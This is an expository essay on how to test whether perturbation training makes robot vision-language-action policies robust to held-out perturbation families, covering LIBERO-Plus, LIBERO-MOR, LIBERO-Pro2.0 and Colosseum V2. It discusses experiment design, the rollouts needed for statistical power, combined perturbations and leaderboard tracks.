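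Augmentation helped when the texture or sharpness of an image changed but did little when its content or geometry changed. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to classify shopfronts photographed in North America, and the error roughly doubled in France, from 27.2% to 56.7%. AugMix lowered the French error by 1.3 points, and the three other augmentations raised it. On photographs of clothing, the average score fell from 77.6 to 55.1 in tests that changed the viewpoint, zoom, size or occlusion. AugMix raised the higher score by 2.8 points and the lower score by 2.2, so it improved recognition slightly without closing the gap.

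### What carries over to robots

In image classification, corruption doesn't change the correct label, since a blurred dog is still a dog. Sensor noise, lighting and background textures likewise don't change the correct action for a robot, so the image results apply most directly to them. A policy trained on several kinds of blur would probably perform better under other changes that remove fine detail, but gain little in dimmer light.

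The results are weaker evidence about moved cameras, which require a new mapping from image to movement, and about moved objects or new starting poses, which require different actions. ImageNet-C contains nothing comparable, so a transfer ratio between noise and blur can't predict how much training on changes in lighting or texture would help with a moved plate. The clothing and shopfront results suggest that it wouldn't help much.

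The networks in these experiments were also mostly ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet alone, whereas VLAs start from image-and-text models trained on far more varied images. The Instagram-trained network's results suggest that broad pretraining can give robustness that doesn't depend on a benchmark's list of corruptions. This may be one reason OpenVLA-OFT_m already coped with most of LIBERO-Plus's lighting changes.

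Finally, a classifier gives one answer per image, while a policy's errors can compound over a rollout. Suppose a rollout consists of 100 decisions, errors are independent, and a single error causes failure. With new lighting, perturbation training halves the error rate per decision from 1% to 0.5%, and success rises from 37% to 61%. On a harder held-out family, the same training halves the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, but success rises only from 0.6% to 8%. The transfer ratio in success rates is about 0.3, even though the error rate per decision halved on both families. Real policies can correct some mistakes from the next camera image, so the effect is usually weaker. But a low transfer ratio in a robot benchmark can partly reflect how hard the held-out family is, and when success on that family is near zero, real improvement may not be visible.

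## How to build a test with held-out perturbation types

Mintun and colleagues advised image-classification researchers to split corruption types, as well as images, into training and test sets. A robotics laboratory can do the same by leaving one perturbation family out of training at a time and comparing each policy with a matched control. This is harder with robots than with images because some perturbations require a different motion and fine-tuning takes substantial resources.

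### Writing down the claim

This procedure tests whether perturbed demonstrations also help with kinds of change they don't contain. Testing a narrower claim about one family requires only new settings of that family, while testing a claim about real kitchens requires a real robot. Before training, the experimenter should write down the starting policy, the amount of training, the tasks, the smallest gain worth detecting (say five percentage points) and one main result. The average gain over the control on held-out families is a sensible main result. Choosing it in advance matters because, even if the perturbed demonstrations had no effect, the chance of a significant difference on at least one of seven independent families would be about 30% at the usual 5% level.

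### Grouping families by what they demand

Perturbations that look different can ask the same thing of a policy, and gains are more likely to carry over between them.

| What the policy must do | Examples | Source of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore a change | Sensor noise, lighting, background, reworded instructions | Replay of recorded motions |
| Remap image to action | Moved camera | Replay of recorded motions |
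| Move differently | New starting pose, moved target, obstacle in the path | New demonstrations from a person, a motion planner or another policy |

An experimenter should split LIBERO-Plus's object-layout family into separate rows for added objects and moved targets, because a policy can ignore an added object that is out of the way, but a moved target requires a new motion.

Researchers can also group perturbations by where they enter the robot's control loop. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 22 perturbations of the LIBERO tasks into vision, language, the robot's sense of its own joints, action execution, and the environment. This grouping helps engineers see which component to repair, but it is less useful for choosing hold-outs because the vision group contains both image noise, which a policy can ignore, and a shifted camera, which it can't ignore.

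Grouping perturbations by what they require of the policy is only a hypothesis about which ones will improve together. In LIBERO-MOR, UniVLA, a VLA, kept between 58% and 65% of its normal success rate under Gaussian noise, changed brightness and camera shake, but only 2.3% under motion blur. Noise and motion blur both require the policy to ignore a change, so a shared requirement doesn't guarantee similar results.

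### Distance and difficulty

The test should report how far each held-out family is from the training data. For changes that affect only the image, the feature-space distance that Mintun and colleagues used would work. It would be a poor measure for a new starting pose, where the difficulty lies in the motion. A simple supplement is to replay the recorded demonstrations under the perturbation and count how many still succeed. If nearly all do, the old motion is still correct and only the input has changed.

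A coarser but useful distinction is whether the training data include another perturbation family that requires the same thing of the policy. Lighting, backgrounds and noise, for example, are all changes a policy could ignore. Holding out lighting while training on the other two is a near test, and holding out every family of this kind is a far test.

Changing when a perturbation occurs also makes the test differ more from training. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compares matched perturbations applied before an attempt and during it. The video-predicting policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the plate or basket had moved beforehand, but in 29.2% when it moved during the attempt. Camera changes had the opposite pattern, with 6.3% success when the change came beforehand and 60.8% when it came during the attempt. Training on one version therefore shouldn't count as training on the other.

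Held-out and trained families should also be about equally hard for the control, because the same improvement per decision can raise success from 5% to 8% on a hard family and from 45% to 70% on an easier one. The experimenter can adjust each perturbation's strength until the control succeeds about half the time. Chen and colleagues provide three strengths for each perturbation, such as delays of one, three or five steps between a command and its execution. All seven of their policies got worse as the delay grew.

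Some perturbations have no usable middle setting. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 0.5% of its normal value when the instruction contained a single distracting clause, the mildest version. An experimenter should report such a family separately instead of forcing a match. After setting the strengths, the experimenter should freeze them and rerun the control on fresh rollouts. Otherwise, the control's unlucky failures during selection would look like gains for the other policies.

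### Seven families, eleven training sets

Suppose a lab works with seven LIBERO-Plus-style perturbation families: camera, noise, lighting, background, language, starting pose and moved targets. Each training set has 21,000 demonstrations, and every run uses the same number of steps and the same settings.

- Seven sets leave out one family each and contain 3,500 demonstrations of each of the other six.
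- One set contains all seven families, with 3,000 demonstrations each. This is the policy a developer would normally release.
- One set is the matched control, with 21,000 demonstrations in unperturbed scenes.
- One set leaves out all four families that the policy could ignore, and one leaves out both families that require new motions.

The control's demonstrations should come from the same sources as the perturbed ones. If a motion planner supplied the new starting poses, it should also supply some demonstrations from ordinary poses, so that the control includes the planner's style of movement. All eleven sets could also include the same ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, just as *LIBERO-Pro2.0* used a half-and-half mixture to preserve a policy's existing skills.

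The table shows invented results for the seven policies that were each trained without one family. Each number is a gain over the control in percentage points, and the bold numbers are for the family that the policy didn't train on.

| Left out of training | Camera | Noise | Lighting | Background | Language | Starting pose | Moved target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | **3** | 12 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 24 | 12 |
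| Noise | 30 | **6** | 6 | 5 | 6 | 25 | 12 |
| Lighting | 31 | 12 | **5** | 4 | 6 | 25 | 13 |
| Background | 30 | 12 | 5 | **4** | 6 | 26 | 12 |
| Language | 29 | 13 | 6 | 5 | **0** | 25 | 11 |
| Starting pose | 30 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 6 | **1** | 12 |
| Moved target | 30 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 25 | **2** |

The average gain is 13.7 points on trained families and 3.0 points on held-out families, a transfer ratio of about 0.22. This ratio is fairer than the one from the LIBERO-Plus experiment, where the only held-out family started with a much lower score than most of the other families. Here every family counts toward both averages, once as held-out and six times as trained, so a family with little room to improve lowers both.

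The laboratory should publish the whole matrix, because the single ratio hides differences between families. The ratio is about 0.5 (15/29) for the four families that a policy could ignore, 0.1 for the camera, and 0.08 for the two families that require new motions. A reader who expects dimmer light in a warehouse would draw a different conclusion from this matrix than one who expects people to bump the camera.

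Lighting has the highest ratio, 5/6, but this may mean only that training on backgrounds and noise covers most of what lighting requires. Testing the policy trained without any of the four ignorable families would check this. If its gain on lighting were one point instead of five, most of the improvement came from related perturbations in the training data. The laboratory should also report unperturbed success for every policy, because a gain under perturbation may come with a loss on the original tasks.

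If the laboratory used only replayed motions, it could build only part of this matrix. It would always have to hold out starting poses and moved targets, so it could not compare their held-out gains with the gains from training on them.

### Rollouts and repeated training runs

To detect a difference δ between two policies that both succeed with probability near p, a standard approximation for the number of rollouts per policy is

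$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\cdot 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.5}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}570$$

The two z values correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. Near 50% success, detecting a five-point difference takes about 1,570 rollouts of each policy in each family. Five of LIBERO-Plus's seven families have about that many instances.

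Other benchmarks use very different numbers of tasks and rollouts. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on 28 tasks, with 200 rollouts for every pair of task and perturbation. This many rollouts were possible because the simulator runs many scenes in parallel on a GPU. The table gives the smallest difference that each benchmark could detect on one kind of perturbation, under the same assumptions.

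| Benchmark | Rollouts per policy | Detectable difference, points |
|---|---|---|
| Colosseum V2, 16 one-armed tasks | 3,200 | 3.5 |
| LIBERO-Plus, five largest families | 1,525–1,601 | 5 |
| LIBERO-Plus, lighting and background | 1,142 and 1,076 | 6 |
| LIBERO-MOR, three strengths together | 600 | 8 |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0, assuming 30 rollouts per task | 240 | 13 |

These figures assume that rollouts are independent, which is optimistic when hundreds of them share a few tasks. Testing both policies on the same instances can reduce the number of instances needed. If two policies with success rates near 50% differ in outcome on only a quarter of the instances, about 785 instances are enough.

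The formula tests whether two particular trained policies differ. It doesn't show that the training method caused the difference, because retraining with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different policy.

Suppose repeated training runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points on each family. With one run per training set and 1,570 rollouts of each policy, the standard error of a gain would be 4.6 points, compared with 1.8 from the rollouts alone. Dividing the same 1,570 rollouts among three runs would reduce the standard error to 3.0. Detecting a five-point gain on a single family would take about seven runs per training set, each with the full 1,570 rollouts, which is a good reason to make the average over families the main result.

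Fine-tuning three times on each of the eleven training sets takes 33 runs. If each run is tested on a third of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus instances, the evaluation takes about 110,000 rollouts, a little more than the 93,800 that Chen and colleagues ran for seven policies. Training takes more compute than the rollouts. A laboratory without enough compute for 33 runs could leave out one demand group at a time, which takes 15 runs including the control and the full set. It would learn less about individual families, but the held-out perturbations would differ more from those in training.

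Any spare runs should go to the control, because every gain in the matrix is measured against it. If a lucky run scores higher on all families, a test with three runs per training set could detect an average held-out gain of about 5.5 points. Five more control runs would lower that to about 4 points. The invented average of 3.0 points would be too small for either design to detect, so a laboratory with those results could not rule out zero transfer.

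### Combined perturbations

A test can hold out a combination of perturbations even when the training data contain each one separately. For example, a policy trained separately on moved cameras and on image noise may never have seen a noisy image from a moved camera.

Fei and colleagues tested pairs of perturbations from six families on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 rollouts per condition. They left out reworded instructions because they suspected that the policy did well on them by ignoring language. For each pair, there are four conditions: neither perturbation, only i, only j, or both. They define the gap as the covariance of the two perturbations among successful rollouts. To calculate it, they take the share of all successes that happened with both perturbations present. From this they subtract the product of two other shares, the successes with i present and the successes with j present.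 If s₀₀, s₁₀, s₀₁ and s₁₁ are the success rates in the four conditions, in the order above, the gap is

$$\Delta_{ij}=\frac{s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

The gap is zero when the share of successes that survives both perturbations equals the product of the shares that survive each one alone. It is negative when the share that survives both is smaller than that product.

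For example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57.3% of rollouts with a moved camera, 71.5% with noise and 36.7% with both. Its unperturbed rate was 97.1%, which gives a gap of −0.008. That looks negligible, but if the two effects were independent, the policy would have succeeded in 57.3 × 71.5 / 97.1, or 42.2%, of rollouts with both, so the shortfall was 5.5 points. All 15 pairs of perturbations have a shortfall by this calculation, ranging from 3.4 to 12.9 points and averaging 6.6. The largest is for a moved camera with a new background. An experimenter should report the shortfall in points, since few readers can judge the size of a covariance.

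Fei and colleagues found that 12 of the 15 gaps were significant in a chi-square test. Their test uses only the counts of successes and ignores the fixed number of attempts behind each count, so it overstates the noise. If the rollouts are independent, a test that includes the number of attempts would find all 15 gaps significant. The evidence of a shortfall is therefore strong for one policy without perturbation training. To learn whether training on single perturbations shrinks the shortfall, a laboratory would test its control and its perturbation-trained policy on the same pairs. Seven families make 21 pairs, which would take about 33,000 rollouts per policy, so the laboratory could start with a few pairs that combine different demands.

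*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a much larger drop. It tested five policies on 20 combinations of perturbations and measured how far each policy fell below its score on the hardest single perturbation in the combination. The paper notes that such a drop doesn't prove the perturbations interact, because two independent perturbations would also produce one. The table gives the range of success rates across the five policies.

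| Combination | Each perturbation alone, % | Together, % |
|---|---|---|
| Changed container opening + new object colour | 70–88 and 87–99 | 9–13 |
| Changed container opening + arm and gripper out of step | 70–88 and 70–84 | 11–13 |
| Both of the above disturbances except colour + new table texture | 70–88, 70–84 and 88–97 | 10–13 |
| Changed object size + new table texture | 81–93 and 88–97 | 74–83 |
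| Blocked plate or basket + arm shifted during the attempt | 15–21 and 63–93 | 60–81 |

The paper concludes from the first three rows that robustness to single perturbations can collapse when they are combined. But five policies with different designs all score near 12.5%, or one task in eight, which is suspicious. A combination that was impossible on seven of the eight test tasks and easy on the other would produce similar results. The paper describes six rounds of human review for the 1,648 single-perturbation instances, but none for the combinations.

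The last row is another reason for doubt. All five policies did far better when the plate or basket was blocked and the arm was displaced than when the plate or basket was only blocked. An extra disturbance is unlikely to make a task so much easier, so perhaps the blocking object didn't appear as intended. Publishing each task's success rate would largely settle both questions.

Some of the other combinations may show a real interaction. π0.5 succeeded in 76.9% of attempts when the plate or basket moved during the attempt, and in 65.3% when the simulator put the carried object back on the table as if dropped. If these effects were independent, it would have succeeded in about 54% of attempts when both happened, but it succeeded in only 22.9%. Until someone verifies that the combinations work as intended, the average shortfall of 6.6 points in LIBERO-Plus is the better estimate of how much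 combining perturbations lowers success beyond their separate effects.

### How a hold-out fails

The same hidden workaround may solve both a trained family and a held-out one. For example, moving the overview camera and covering it would count as separate families, but a policy that relies on the wrist camera would handle both. Disturbing the wrist camera as well would expose this. A high ratio in the matrix is another warning sign, and families that transfer almost completely in both directions should count as one.

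LIBERO-Plus's hardest difficulty level contains the instances that none of its four reference models solved. Some may be impossible, since Fei and colleagues describe no check that a competent policy could solve them. If a fifth of a family's instances are impossible, every measured gain on that family is a fifth smaller than the gain on its solvable instances. This cancels out in a ratio of trained to held-out gains on the same family, but it distorts comparisons between families.

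For changes that leave the correct motion intact, a successful replay shows that the task is physically possible, but not that the images still contain enough information, for instance in dense fog. A person could check that by steering the arm while seeing only the altered images. For new motions, the experimenter could test whether each perturbed scene has a solution by running a motion planner that knows the exact positions of all objects. Morgan and colleagues use such planners to produce their demonstrations, and the same planners could be used for this test.

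Developers can also tune to the held-out families without training on them. If a team tries ten learning rates and keeps the one with the best held-out score, it has used those families as development data. A strict remedy is to leave two families out of training at a time, choose the settings on one and report the result on the other. Seven families make 21 such pairs, so each setting the team tries needs 21 training runs. A design that needs fewer runs fixes the roles in advance, with four families for training, one for choosing settings and two for the final test, but the result depends on which two families are in the test.

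A perturbation type stops being held out after publication, even when everyone is honest. If a paper reports that policies fail when commands arrive late, other teams will add delays to their training data, and they would be right to if delays matter in practice. Chen and colleagues list the exact settings for every perturbation in LIBERO-MOR, such as blur lengths of 5, 9 and 15 pixels, which lets others both reproduce the test and train on it.

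### Private and rotating families

An organiser can delay developers' training on held-out perturbations by keeping some families secret and running submitted policies on its own computers. But developers then can't see how their policies fail on those families, and readers have to trust the organiser's test. The organiser also has to pay for the simulation and make many different policies run on one system.

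Repeated submissions inflate a team's best score even when the test is secret. With 1,570 rollouts, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the best of 20 equally good submissions would score about 2.4 points too high on average. A limit of two or three submissions per team would keep this inflation small. To show that the test hasn't changed, the organiser could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden test file before the competition and the file itself afterwards. LIBERO-MOR publishes a fingerprint of its list of test cases, though for reproducibility rather than secrecy.

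Rotation, which replaces the hidden families each year and releases the old ones as training data, is the only one of these measures that keeps producing conditions nobody has trained for. Its main drawback is the work of checking new families. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* used 19,776 rollouts and more than 82 hours of video to validate its 1,648 instances. At that rate, a new family of 1,570 instances would take about 78 hours of viewing. Scores from different years also wouldn't be comparable unless the organiser reran several older policies on each new set.

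### A second simulator

Testing in another simulator helps avoid mistaking a policy that has only learned how one renderer draws scenes for a robust one. Morgan and colleagues built Colosseum V2 on the ManiSkill simulator. Its 19 perturbations, including one that applies all the others at once, cover colours, textures, lighting, cameras, instructions, object sizes and starting positions. They train policies only on unperturbed demonstrations, 100 per task. If developers follow the same rule, all the perturbations are held out from the fine-tuning data. They report that a full evaluation takes less than half a day.

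A policy fine-tuned on LIBERO can't run unchanged in the second simulator, because the tasks, cameras and format of the action commands differ. A laboratory would learn more by repeating the leave-one-out procedure there and checking whether the same perturbation families transfer. This would roughly double the amount of training, and the laboratory would have to generate the perturbed demonstrations itself.

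Low success rates also limit what Colosseum V2 can currently measure. Without any perturbation, ACT's success rate averaged 29.2% on the one-armed tasks and 44.5% on the two-armed ones, and π0.5's averaged 21.2% and 12.6%. Morgan and colleagues therefore averaged each perturbation's effect only over tasks with a success rate of at least 10% without perturbation.

Simulated results also predict real-robot results imperfectly. Morgan and colleagues compared simulation with hardware for one ACT policy on five tasks under seven conditions, with 20 real attempts each. Simulated success explained about half of the variation in real success (R² = 0.49). After they divided each score by the unperturbed score, simulation and hardware still differed by 12.3 points on average. Agreement between two simulators would make a transfer result more credible, but it couldn't replace a hardware test when the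 expected gain is only a few points.

### Separate leaderboard tracks

Separate leaderboard tracks take much less work than any of these tests. One track would be for policies trained without the benchmark's perturbation families, and the other for policies trained on them. Each entry would list the perturbation families in its training data and the amount of extra training. The leaderboard that Fei and colleagues publish with their model currently mixes the two kinds of policy.

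If perturbation-trained and zero-shot policies competed in separate tracks, organisers would have to rely on what developers declare, especially about pretraining data too large to search for moved cameras or odd lighting. Each track would have fewer entries, and teams might dislike the loss of a single winner. Tracks would keep readers from mistaking a perturbation-trained score for a zero-shot one, which is reason enough to adopt them now, but they don't measure transfer.

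A third track could require the leave-one-out matrix and a matched control. The robot benchmarks discussed here each meet part of this requirement. Colosseum V2 and LIBERO-MOR evaluate policies fine-tuned without the perturbations, LIBERO-Pro2.0 separates training tasks from test tasks, and *Many Ways to Succeed* trains on two LIBERO-Plus families and tests on the other five. Developers who train on a benchmark's perturbations could then submit their results openly and show how much of the gain carried over to the held-out families.
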